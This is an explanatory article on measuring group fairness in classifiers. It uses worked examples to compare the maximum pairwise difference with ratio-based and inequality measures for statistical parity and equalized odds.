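# The Maximum Pairwise Difference as a Measure of Group Fairness: What It Misses and What Could Replace It

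## Group rates, statistical parity and equalized odds

A classifier is a program that sorts people into categories such as "approve" and "deny". It satisfies group fairness, roughly, if it treats demographic groups alike. Researchers check this by computing a rate for each group, such as the share of applicants a bank's model approves, and comparing the rates. One widely used comparison is the maximum pairwise difference, the highest group rate minus the lowest. It underlies the usual measures of the two best-known fairness criteria, statistical parity and equalized odds. Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025), in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, argue that such measures "may overlook small-scale relative differences" and propose replacing them with inequality measures such as the Gini index.

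### Four rates from one table of counts

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, work with an invented bank that receives more mortgage applications than its staff can investigate. A classifier preselects the applicants it predicts will repay on time, and the staff look only at those. The test data cover 8,000 applicants whose repayment record the bank knows. Of these, 6,000 have been in the housing market for a long time ("experienced") and 2,000 are newer to it ("young"). One version of the classifier gives these counts:

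| | Experienced | Young |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repaid, selected (true positives) | 1,400 | 140 |
| Repaid, not selected (false negatives) | 600 | 60 |
| Did not repay, selected (false positives) | 1,200 | 540 |
| Did not repay, not selected (true negatives) | 2,800 | 1,260 |
| Total | 6,000 | 2,000 |

Four rates follow by division.

| Rate | Meaning here | Experienced | Young |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
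| Base rate | Share of the group who repaid | 2,000 / 6,000 = 0.333 | 200 / 2,000 = 0.100 |
| Selection rate | Share of the group the model selects | 2,600 / 6,000 = 0.433 | 680 / 2,000 = 0.340 |
| True positive rate | Share of repayers the model selects | 1,400 / 2,000 = 0.700 | 140 / 200 = 0.700 |
| False positive rate | Share of non-repayers the model selects | 1,200 / 4,000 = 0.300 | 540 / 1,800 = 0.300 |

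The base rate depends only on the people in the group, while the other three rates also depend on the model's decisions. The rates also have different denominators. The young group has 2,000 members, but its true positive rate is calculated from only the 200 who repaid.

"Positive" means the label being counted. In the bank example, it is the outcome applicants want. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) warn in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that models built to find high-risk people, such as likely defaulters, commonly use "positive" for the undesirable outcome. A false positive in such a model is a person wrongly flagged, while in the bank example it is a person wrongly approved.

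### Statistical parity

Write A for a person's group, Y for the true label and Ŷ for the model's prediction, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. A classifier satisfies statistical parity, also called demographic parity, if its selection rates are equal across groups. For every pair of groups a and b,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

Statistical parity means that Ŷ is independent of A, so knowing someone's group doesn't help in guessing the prediction, and vice versa. The bank's classifier fails this criterion because 0.433 is not equal to 0.340.

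Statistical parity can also be defined as each group making up the same fraction of the people selected as of the whole pool. Young applicants are 25% of the bank's pool, but only 680 of the 3,280 people selected, or about 21%. Bargh and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent and report that Dutch institutions use the second one, for instance in an investigation of checks on student grants. An auditor can compute these shares from the predictions and group memberships without knowing Y, and so without waiting ten years to see who repays.

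The idea entered machine learning as a remedy for bad training data. *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (Calders et al., 2009) addresses data sets whose labels depend on some attribute without justification, because a biased process produced them or because their sources used different labelling criteria. A classifier trained on such data reproduces the dependency, so Calders and colleagues looked for accurate models whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute.

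*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) builds a tolerance into the definition of statistical parity. Two groups satisfy statistical parity "up to bias ε" if the total variation distance between their outcome distributions is at most ε. That distance is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute differences in probability. With only two outcomes, it equals the absolute difference between the selection rates, so measuring a parity violation by subtraction dates back to at least 2011.

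Dwork and colleagues did not think parity was enough for fairness. A firm could select unqualified members of a group at the rate parity requires and later cite their poor results to justify discriminating against the group. Parity for a whole group also does not guarantee parity for its subsets, so a firm could still target particular members.

### Equalized odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeated the complaint about unqualified selections and pressed another. If the true outcome is more common in one group than in another, parity rules out the classifier that predicts every outcome correctly. They found it hard to call such a classifier discriminatory, and proposed a condition that always permits it. A predictor satisfies equalized odds if Ŷ is independent of A conditional on Y. For yes-or-no labels this comes to two equations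 for every pair of groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

The first equation equalizes the true positive rates, and the second equalizes the false positive rates. The bank's classifier satisfies both, with a true positive rate of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.30 in each group. Being young makes no difference to the chance of selection among applicants who will repay, or among those who will not. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only the first equation.

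Equalized odds assumes that the labels are correct. This is reasonable when the label records whether a loan was repaid, but much less so in hiring, where the "true" label is often an earlier employer's decision, including any prejudice that influenced it.

Another objection to equalized odds is that enforcing it can make predictions less accurate for some group than they had to be. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, but real predictors work from incomplete information, and Barocas and colleagues point out that the best predictor available will generally have unequal error rates when base rates differ. They reply that unequal error rates still show who is harmed by the mistakes, and that reporting them gives decision makers a reason to collect better data. Measuring error rates can therefore be useful even where strictly enforcing equal rates would be a bad idea.

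Statistical parity and equalized odds cannot distinguish some cases that many people would judge differently. Hardt and colleagues construct two such cases. In one, the most accurate score uses group membership directly, or a stand-in for it such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the most accurate score uses wealth, which determines the probability of repayment and is correlated with group. Group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution in both cases, so no quantity computed from group rates can distinguish them. This includes the maximum pairwise difference and any replacement computed from the same rates.

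### Why the two conditions conflict

Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes, and the base rates of two groups are 0.5 and 0.2. Both groups have a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, so equalized odds holds. But the classifier selects exactly the people whose true label is positive, so each group's selection rate equals its base rate. The selection rates therefore differ by 0.3, and statistical parity fails.

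The general case takes a few lines of algebra. The people a model selects are either true positives or false positives, so in any group with base rate p,

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose equalized odds holds, so that two groups with base rates p₀ and p₁ share the same TPR and FPR. Subtracting one selection rate from the other leaves

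difference in selection rates = (p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR).

Parity requires this product to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR, as Bargh and colleagues prove. A classifier with TPR equal to FPR is useless in practice. It selects the same share of the people who will repay as of the people who will not, which is no better than selecting at random.

They illustrate the choice with four versions of the bank's classifier, the second of which is tabulated above. Each cell gives the experienced group's rate, then the young group's.

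| Version | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalent to random selection | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| Equalized odds | 0.43, 0.34 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| Parity with equal true positive rates | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.26 |
| Parity with equal false positive rates | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.45, 0.80 | 0.30, 0.30 |

Only the random version satisfies all the criteria. The third version achieves parity by selecting young applicants who would not repay at about two and a half times the rate of experienced applicants who would not repay. The fourth rejects more than half of the experienced applicants who would have repaid, compared with a fifth of the young ones.

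The product formula also shows how large the conflict is. If the base rates are 0.02 apart, a classifier with equalized odds can miss parity by at most 0.02, which few people would worry about. With the bank's base rates, the gap is 0.233 × 0.4, or about 0.093. If the true positive rate rises to 0.9 and the false positive rate falls to 0.1 in both groups, the gap doubles to 0.187, although the model makes fewer mistakes in both groups. A growing difference in selection rates therefore does not by itself mean that a model has got worse. Bargh and colleagues recommend examining the base rates before relying on parity.

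Weerts, in the online course text *Group Fairness Metrics*, connects the choice of condition to a view about harm. Comparing selection rates makes sense if the prediction itself brings a benefit or burden, such as a job interview or a fraud inspection, while comparing error rates makes sense if the harm lies in being misjudged. *Common fairness metrics*, from the documentation of the Python fairness library Fairlearn, adds that parity assumes either that the data misrepresent the world or that they represent it accurately and the world is unjust. If neither is true, a parity gap may not mean much.

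### Measuring the size of a violation

The bank's second classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly because its inventors picked the numbers. In practice, rates computed from real people almost never match to the last decimal, if only because of chance. Even synthetic data show this once someone trains a model on them. Weerts fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, to an artificial hiring data set:

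| Group | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 0.149 | 0.739 | 0.040 |
| Men | 0.226 | 0.811 | 0.055 |
| Non-binary applicants | 0.108 | 0.643 | 0.023 |

The model violates both conditions, but so would a model with selection rates of 0.226 and 0.225, or one that rejected every woman. An exact condition is either met or violated, so comparing models, or monitoring one over time, requires measuring how far the rates are from equality.

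There are two basic ways to do it. For the selection rates of the bank's second classifier they give:

Absolute difference: 0.433 − 0.340 = 0.093, where 0 means equality.

Ratio: 0.340 / 0.433 = 0.78, where 1 means equality.

The difference is in percentage points, so it converts directly into a number of people per 1,000 applicants. If the bank had selected young applicants at the experienced group's rate, it would have selected about 93 more of every 1,000 young applicants. The ratio shows that a young applicant's chance of selection is 78% of an experienced applicant's. It doesn't show how many people are affected, because rates of 0.34 and 0.433 give the same ratio as rates of 0.034 and 0.0433.

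Barocas and colleagues present the two as alternative ways to relax parity. The additive version requires one group's selection rate to be at least the other's minus ε. The ratio version requires the first rate divided by the second to be at least 1 − ε. These can disagree even with the same ε. At ε = 0.2 the bank passes the additive test comfortably, since 0.093 is less than half the allowance, and narrowly fails the ratio test, since 0.78 is below 0.8. (A ratio of 0.8 is also the threshold in the four-fifths rule of US employment law.)

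In 2011, Dwork and colleagues measured parity between groups by the difference between probabilities, using total variation. They also defined a distance based on the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, and suggested it may be the better choice for comparing how a classifier treats two individuals.

In Weerts's hiring model, the difference between the selection rates of men and non-binary applicants is 0.12 and the ratio is 0.48. Non-binary applicants are therefore selected less than half as often as men, though a difference of 12 percentage points may sound moderate. Weerts treats the low rates as a reason to investigate, but does not call the disparity a problem based on either figure without knowing more about the context.

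## How the maximum pairwise difference is calculated

Selection rates in Weerts's hiring model differ by 0.077 between men and women, 0.041 between women and non-binary applicants, and 0.118 between men and non-binary applicants. The maximum pairwise difference is the largest of these, 0.118.

Sheng and colleagues observe that many fairness measures have the same two steps. The first computes one number for each group, such as its selection rate, and the second takes the largest difference between any two of those numbers. The steps are independent, so an auditor can choose a different rate or a different way to compare the groups without changing the other step.

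Write w₁, …, w_d for the numbers of the d groups. Then

maximum pairwise difference = max over all i, j of |wᵢ − wⱼ|.

The maximum pairwise difference always equals the highest wᵢ minus the lowest, because no two values can be further apart than those two. With ten groups, this means there is no need to compare all 45 pairs.

Software packages do it both ways. Fairlearn subtracts the lowest group value from the highest, and so does the code for yardstick's *Equalized odds*, a function in a package for the statistical language R. The code for mlr3fairness' *Groupwise Operations* (2023), from another R package, computes every pairwise distance and keeps the largest. (Its help text describes the result as the smallest difference, but the code returns the largest.)

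### Two classes: an 18-person example

For a yes-or-no classifier, the measure of statistical parity uses selection rates:

statistical parity difference = max over a, a′ of |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′)|.

Equalized odds involves two rates per group, so there are two gaps to combine. The usual choice is to take a second maximum, over the true label y:

equalized odds difference = max over y of max over a, a′ of |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a′)|.

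Setting y = 1 gives the gap in true positive rates, and y = 0 gives the gap in false positive rates. The result is the larger of the two gaps.

Fairlearn's documentation lists the true labels, predictions and groups of 18 imaginary people, which is few enough to count by hand:

| | Group a | Group b | Group c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Selection rate | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
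| True positive rate | 1/2 = 0.50 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| False positive rate | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0/1 = 0.00 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

The statistical parity difference is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. The gap in true positive rates is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and the gap in false positive rates is 1.00 − 0.00 = 1.00, so the equalized odds difference is 1.0, the worst possible score. That score depends on three people. The model selected both actual negatives in group a and rejected the only one in group b.

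Suppose the model had also wrongly selected group b's one actual negative. Group b's false positive rate would rise from 0 to 1, which would shrink the gap in false positive rates to 1.00 − 0.67 = 0.33 and lower the equalized odds difference from 1.0 to 0.33. So one more mistake would make the model look much fairer. The statistical parity difference would stay at 0.25, because group b's selection rate would rise to 0.67, still below group a's.

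If group b had no actual negatives, its false positive rate would be 0/0 and the equalized odds difference would be undefined. The mlr3fairness function returns a missing value whenever any group's metric is missing.

Fairlearn takes the larger of the two gaps by default but also offers their mean, which here is 0.6. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues, 2025) defines an equalized odds distance for two groups as the sum of the two gaps, so it can be as high as 2. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which version each one uses. Yardstick takes the larger gap but uses specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. The result is the same because subtracting every group's rate from one doesn't change the distances between them.

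### More than two classes

Some classifiers choose among several labels. Each label then has its own selection rate in each group, and the measure of statistical parity takes another maximum, over the labels:

max over y of max over a, a′ of |P(Ŷ = y | A = a) − P(Ŷ = y | A = a′)|.

Take an invented lender that approves applications, refers them to a human, or denies them.

| | Approve | Refer | Deny |
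| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Group 2 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Group 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The score is 0.25, which is the gap in denial rates. An auditor who looked only at approvals would have found a gap of 0.10. With only two labels, taking the maximum over labels makes no difference, because each group's "yes" and "no" rates add up to one, so the two gaps are the same size.

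Equalized odds generalizes in the same way. For every combination of a true label y′ and a predicted label y, the auditor compares P(Ŷ = y | Y = y′, A = a) between groups, then keeps the largest gap across all combinations. Each group has nine rates with three labels and a hundred with ten, many of which will be estimated from very few people.

These formulas also serve as requirements. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, require the largest gap for each label to be at most a tolerance α. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025) has a similar condition, with a tolerance c. Sheng and colleagues mention that a mean or a sum could replace the maximum over labels. For the invented lender, the mean would be 0.18, between the gap in approvals and the larger gap in denials.

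### Predictions that are numbers

A regression model predicts a quantity, such as a salary or a credit limit, so there is no selection rate to compare. There is, however, a selection rate for every possible cut-off. For each value t, one can ask what share of a group has a prediction of t or less. That share, plotted against t, is the group's cumulative distribution. The measure of statistical parity is the largest vertical distance between any two groups' curves:

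sup over t of max over a, a′ of |P(f(X) ≤ t | A = a) − P(f(X) ≤ t | A = a′)|,

where f(X) is the prediction and "sup" is the counterpart of a maximum when there are infinitely many values to try. Statisticians know the distance between two such curves as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. In effect, the formula turns the regression model into a yes-or-no classifier at every cut-off and reports the worst maximum pairwise difference among them. The true curves are usually unknown, so Sheng and colleagues estimate them from the data.

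The result is a share of people, so it may not reflect how far apart the predictions are. Suppose a model predicts salaries of 20, 30, 40 and 50 thousand for the four members of one group. If the predictions for the other group are 21, 31, 41 and 51 thousand, the distance is 0.25, because a quarter of the first group and none of the second are at or below a cut-off of 20 thousand. If they are 20, 30, 40 and 500 thousand, the distance is also 0.25. Another option Fairlearn suggests for regression is to compare the average prediction in each group. The averages are 35 and 36 thousand in the first case, and 35 and 147.5 thousand in the second.

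Sheng and colleagues found no counterpart of equalized odds for regression, so they propose one. Their measure is the largest difference between groups in some measure of prediction quality, such as mean squared error. Step two is unchanged, but the result no longer lies between 0 and 1. Its size depends on the units of the prediction. For example, expressing salaries in dollars instead of thousands of dollars would multiply a difference in mean squared error by a million.

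### Distance from the overall rate

The other common way to score a violation compares each group with the whole population. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018) defines statistical parity as every group's selection rate being equal to the overall selection rate, and then allows some deviation. Fairlearn computes the largest such deviation if the user asks for differences "to overall" instead of "between groups". *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) uses the name "max-gap fairness" for measures that compare each group with the average.

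The two scores are never very far apart. Let r be the overall rate, let D be the largest deviation |wᵢ − r| of any group from it, and let M be the maximum pairwise difference. Then

D ≤ M ≤ 2D.

To prove this, note that the overall rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by group size, so r lies between the lowest rate and the highest. Every group's rate lies in the same interval, which has length M, so no group can be further than M from r. That gives D ≤ M. For the other half, split the interval at r:

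M = (highest − r) + (r − lowest) ≤ D + D.

The argument also applies to error rates. The overall true positive rate, for instance, is an average of the groups' true positive rates, weighted by each group's number of actual positives.

In the 18-person example, the model selects ten people, so the overall selection rate is 0.556. Group a's rate is furthest from it, at a distance of 0.194, while the maximum pairwise difference is 0.25. The overall true positive rate is 0.50, and the rates for groups b and c are each 0.10 away from it on opposite sides. The maximum pairwise difference in true positive rates is therefore 0.20, which is twice that distance and so reaches the upper limit.

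Where a case falls within these limits depends on group sizes. Suppose two groups have selection rates of 0.5 and 0.1, so that the maximum pairwise difference is 0.4 regardless of their sizes. If the groups are equally large, the overall rate is 0.3 and the largest deviation is 0.2. If the group with the higher rate has 990 people and the other has 10, the overall rate is 0.496 and the largest deviation is 0.396.

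The factor of two matters when setting a tolerance. Keeping every group within 0.1 of the overall rate guarantees only that no two groups differ by more than 0.2. To guarantee a maximum pairwise difference of at most 0.1, the tolerance has to be 0.05. Xian and Zhao use a related fact to reduce computation. All pairwise gaps are at most α exactly when some central value lies within α/2 of every group's rate (the midpoint of the highest and lowest rates will do). With 50 groups, this replaces 1,225 pairwise comparisons with 50 comparisons to that central value, which their algorithm finds as it runs.

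### Why people use it

One attraction is that the score is in percentage points, which a manager or a judge can understand without knowing any statistics.

The maximum pairwise difference also works for any number of groups without a reference group. Some tools instead use a signed difference between an "unprivileged" and a "privileged" group, both of which the user has to name in advance. Unlike the signed difference, the maximum doesn't show which group the model favours, so an auditor who reports only the maximum should also name the groups with the highest and lowest values.

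The best argument for the maximum, though, is that it doesn't average away the worst-off group's disadvantage. Suppose nine groups have a selection rate of 0.5 and a tenth has a rate of 0.1. The maximum pairwise difference is 0.4. Sinigaglia and colleagues list an alternative that adds up the absolute differences over all ordered pairs of groups and divides by the number of groups squared. Here that average is only 0.072, because most pairs consist of two groups with the same rate. Adding more groups with a rate of 0.5 would lower the average further, even if the tenth group's rate stayed at 0.1. By contrast, if the maximum pairwise difference is 0.05, no two groups in the comparison are more than five percentage points apart.

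### The 0.1 convention

A common upper limit for an acceptable difference is 0.1. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, calls a statistical parity difference below 0.1 "broadly acceptable", attributes this to common practice in the fairness literature, and notes that it is a research convention with no legal force in any of the areas studied. Narla also built a monitor that adds up how far a deployed model's difference exceeds 0.1, less a small allowance, and raises an alert once the total is large enough.

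Software makers also use the convention. Red Hat's *Monitoring model bias*, part of the documentation for its OpenShift AI platform, calls a model "reasonably fair" if the signed difference between two groups' selection rates is between −0.1 and 0.1, and unfair otherwise, though users can set a different threshold. TrustyAI's *Bias metrics* uses the same range, but this is hardly independent support, since TrustyAI computes these metrics for Red Hat's platform.

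Red Hat and TrustyAI both explain the band by suggesting that differences inside it may come from other factors, such as sample size. That can be true of small samples, but Red Hat's example covers 5,000 predictions. If half came from each group and selection rates were near 0.5, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.014, so a real difference of 0.09 would be easy to tell from noise. The band makes more sense as a judgement about how much inequality to tolerate, but neither source argues for it on that basis.

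A TrustyAI tutorial describes the band as the two groups' rates varying by "+/-10%". This is a difference in percentage points, so selection rates of 0.02 and 0.11 are inside the band even though one is more than five times the other.

The same 0.1 threshold is also looser for some forms of the measure than for others. Suppose a reference group has a selection rate of 0.50 and two other groups have rates of 0.41 and 0.59. A tool that compares each group only with the reference group would pass both, since each differs from it by 0.09. But the two groups differ from each other by 0.18, so the maximum pairwise difference exceeds the threshold.

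### What the maximum discards

Only the highest and lowest group rates affect the score. The table below shows four invented models, each with five groups of 1,000 people. It uses the average pairwise difference that Sinigaglia and colleagues list, and the last column shows how many more people the model would have to select to raise every group's rate to at least 0.5.

| Selection rates | Maximum pairwise difference | Average pairwise difference | Additional selections |
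| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.128 | 1,000 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.192 | 1,000 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.128 | 400 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.128 | 1,600 |

All four models score 0.4. One pair of groups differs by 0.4 in the top row, compared with four pairs in the second row. Most people would probably call the second model more unequal, and its average pairwise difference is higher. But both models would need 1,000 more selections to bring every group up to 0.5, so it isn't obvious that scoring them equally is a mistake.

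The bottom two rows are harder to defend. A model that leaves one group behind gets the same score as a model that leaves four behind, although four times as many people are affected. The average pairwise difference doesn't distinguish these two models either, so taking account of every group is not enough by itself to solve the problem. (The Gini and PQ indices, which Sheng and colleagues propose as replacements, also use every group's rate.)

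This matters for anyone tracking a model over time. Suppose a team starts with rates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, then raises one of the two lowest groups to 0.3 and lowers one of the two highest to 0.3. The result is the top row of the table, and the score is unchanged. Sheng and colleagues want a measure to fall whenever someone narrows the gap between two groups in this way, a property nicknamed "Robin Hood", and they point out that the maximum pairwise difference lacks it. They also ran a simulation in which they added more and more groups between two fixed extremes. For a model trained without a fairness constraint, the maximum pairwise difference stayed the same throughout, as the formula implies.

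Once the rates are known, group sizes don't affect the score. This is useful because if larger groups counted for more, a model could treat a small minority badly with little effect on its score, and small minorities are often the people a fairness audit is meant to protect. The drawback is that a few people can determine the result. Narla evaluated models on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants. The test set of 1,235 people included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. One model's equalized odds difference was 1.000 with those eight people included and 0.296 without them.

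The score also depends on how the auditor draws the groups. In Fairlearn's example, merging groups a and b gives a combined selection rate of 0.60, compared with 0.50 for group c. This lowers the statistical parity difference from 0.25 to 0.10, even though the model hasn't changed. Merging groups cannot raise the score, because the merged group's rate is an average of the original groups' rates and so lies between them. For the same reason, splitting a group cannot lower the score.

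## Why a small difference can hide a large ratio

Selection rates of 1% and 2% have a maximum pairwise difference of 0.01, and so do rates of 50% and 51%. In the first case, the model selects people in one group twice as often as people in the other. In the second, the rates are nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.98.

Sheng and colleagues say that such measures may overlook "small-scale relative differences". They probably mean large relative differences between low rates, such as 1% and 2%, since a small relative difference, such as that between 50% and 51%, looks small as a ratio too. This reading fits their observation that the maximum pairwise difference is not scale-invariant. Dividing every group's rate by ten also divides the score by ten, although the ratios between the groups' rates stay the same.

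The min-max ratio uses only two groups, but it distinguishes 1% against 2% from 50% against 51% because it compares rates by division. The average pairwise difference uses every group's rate and scores both cases the same. Using every group's rate therefore isn't what solves the problem, although they credit the Gini and PQ indices with solving it "by evaluating the entire output distribution".

### From a difference to a relative gap

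Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, worked out how the two scales are related when there are two groups. They use the relative gap, which is one minus the min-max ratio, so that 0 means equality on both scales. Write M for the difference and R for the relative gap. Then

R = 1 − lowest / highest = (highest − lowest) / highest = M / highest.

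(If both rates are zero, they set R to 0.) The relative gap is therefore the difference divided by the highest rate. Here is a difference of 0.01 at several levels:

| Rates | Min-max ratio | Relative gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00 and 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.04 and 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.19 and 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 and 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

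No rate can exceed 1, so R is never smaller than M. Without more information, that is all M reveals about R. Knowing roughly where the rates lie helps a lot. Suppose they all lie between a and b. The highest rate is then at most b, and it is at least a + M, because the lowest rate is at least a. Dividing M by these two limits gives

M / b ≤ R ≤ M / (a + M).

For a difference of 0.01, the limits are as follows in five of the ranges that Yeh and colleagues plotted:

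| Range of the rates | Smallest possible R | Largest possible R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 to 0.41 | 0.024 | 0.500 |
| 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.029 | 0.048 |
| 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| 0.85 to 0.94 | 0.011 | 0.012 |

The second and fourth ranges are equally wide, but the difference is a much better guide to the relative gap in the fourth. This depends mostly on how close the lower end of the range is to zero.

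When rates are well away from zero, an auditor can estimate the relative gap from the difference by taking the midpoint of the two limits. Yeh and colleagues prove that this estimate is off by at most (1 − a/b)/2, which is 0.21 for rates between 0.4 and 0.7. An algebra mistake makes their bound much looser than necessary. The error is at most half the distance between the two limits, and that half-distance never exceeds (1 − √(a/b))²/2, or 0.03 for the same rates. So the auditor's choice of measure rarely matters in the middle of the scale.

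As Yeh and colleagues point out, limiting the difference to T puts no useful limit on the relative gap, since rates of 0 and T have a relative gap of 1. By the identity, however, limiting the relative gap to T also limits the difference to T, so the classifier meets any tolerance of T or more on the difference. Yeh and colleagues reverse this inequality, saying that the classifier meets every tolerance T′ ≤ T. Rates of 0.9 and 1.0 are a counterexample, because their relative gap and difference are both 0.1, so they fail a tolerance of 0.05 on the difference. If no rate exceeds b, the limit on the difference tightens to bT. For example, a relative gap of at most 0.2 among rates below 0.1 keeps the difference below 0.02.

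Low rates also make the 0.1 convention easy to satisfy. A difference can't exceed the highest rate, so if every group's rate is under 10%, the model always passes, even if one group's rate is zero.

A tighter tolerance can have the same weakness. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) evaluates software for prior authorization, in which a health insurer decides in advance whether to cover a treatment. The error rates were 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, a gap that is small both as a difference and as a ratio. But the tolerance was five percentage points, nearly as large as the error rates. To pass, the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference has to lie within the tolerance. For women and men, that interval extends about 1.2 points either side of the estimate. Error rates of 2.8% and 6.3% would therefore probably have passed too,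 even though errors would have been more than twice as common in one group.

### Several groups and several labels

Yeh and colleagues left the case of three or more groups open, but for statistical parity with a yes-or-no classifier, the identity and its bounds hold for any number of groups. For any two groups with rates u ≤ v, u is at least the lowest rate and v is at most the highest, so u/v is at least lowest/highest. The two groups with the largest difference therefore also have the smallest ratio. In Weerts's hiring model, for instance, the relative gap is 0.118 / 0.226 = 0.52.

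With more than two labels, the identity still holds for each label but can fail for the overall scores. The invented lender that approves, refers or denies applications shows why:

| | Approve | Refer | Deny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest rate | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Relative gap | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

An auditor who took the maximum over labels would report a difference of 0.25, which comes from denials, and a relative gap of 0.67, which comes from referrals.

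### A test on random models

The bounds show which combinations of M and R are arithmetically possible. Yeh and colleagues also checked which ones logistic regressions can produce on two data sets. In COMPAS, they compared African-American and Caucasian defendants. In LIAR, a collection of political statements labelled as lies or not, they compared Democrats and Republicans. They looked at gaps in false positive rates, false negative rates (the share of actual positives that a model predicts as negative) and overall accuracy, with and without group membership as an input. For each setting, they drew 1.5 million sets of model weights at random, with each weight between −10 and 10, and computed M and R for each resulting model.

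False positive and false negative rates ranged from 0 to 1, and their combinations of M and R covered much of the possible region. Accuracy stayed between about 0.3 and 0.7, and its combinations fell close to a straight line because this narrower range limits how much the relative gap can vary for a given difference. A difference of 0.1 means a relative gap of between 0.14 and 0.25 when rates are between 0.3 and 0.7, but it could mean a gap of anything from 0.1 to 1 when rates can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

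The range of accuracy is probably narrow because the weights are random. Random weights can easily produce a model that predicts "positive" for everyone, which has a false positive rate of 1, or one that predicts "negative" for everyone, which has a false positive rate of 0. The accuracies of these two models are the base rate and one minus the base rate, respectively, and both are near 0.5 if the labels are roughly balanced. Accuracy near 0 or 1 requires getting almost everyone wrong or right, which random weights seldom do.

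Removing group membership and its close proxies from the inputs made large differences in error rates much rarer. A model that has group membership can decide by group alone, giving one group a false positive rate of 1 and the other a rate of 0, but this is hard without it. The relative gaps still ranged from 0 to 1, however. Yeh and colleagues therefore warn that a model may satisfy a limit on the difference even if nobody has made it fairer.

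Random models are mostly bad classifiers, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often it happens in practice. When Yeh and colleagues trained models for accuracy and fairness together, many results did lie close to a single line. They recommend the ratio unless an application gives a specific reason to prefer the difference, and publishing both if a model was trained on the difference. They also asked five teams that had recently published fairness papers why they chose their measure. All five had used the difference simply because earlier papers had, so its popularity is weak evidence that it is the better measure.

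### When one error rate masks the other

Equalized odds adds another way to lose a large ratio. Suppose a fraud detector has these rates:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Difference | Min-max ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| False positive rate | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

By default, Fairlearn reports the larger difference, 0.06, which comes from the true positive rates. The detector wrongly flags 10 of every 1,000 honest people in the first group and 40 of every 1,000 in the second, but this fourfold ratio doesn't affect the score. The score would still be 0.06 if the false positive rates were equal, or if they were 0 and 0.06. Averaging the two differences gives 0.045, which doesn't reveal the ratio either.

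Fairlearn also has a ratio version, which by default reports the smaller of the two ratios. Here that is 0.25, which makes the gap in false positives obvious. But the ratio version can also hide a disparity. If the true positive rates were 0.40 and 0.80, the detector would catch half as large a share of the fraud in one group as in the other. The ratio of those rates would be 0.50, so the score would stay at 0.25, and only the difference version would change, to 0.40. It is safer to report the two error rates separately. One participant in a Fairlearn developers' discussion of another combined metric gave similar advice, recommending separate metrics for false positives and false negatives because they make trade-offs more explicit.

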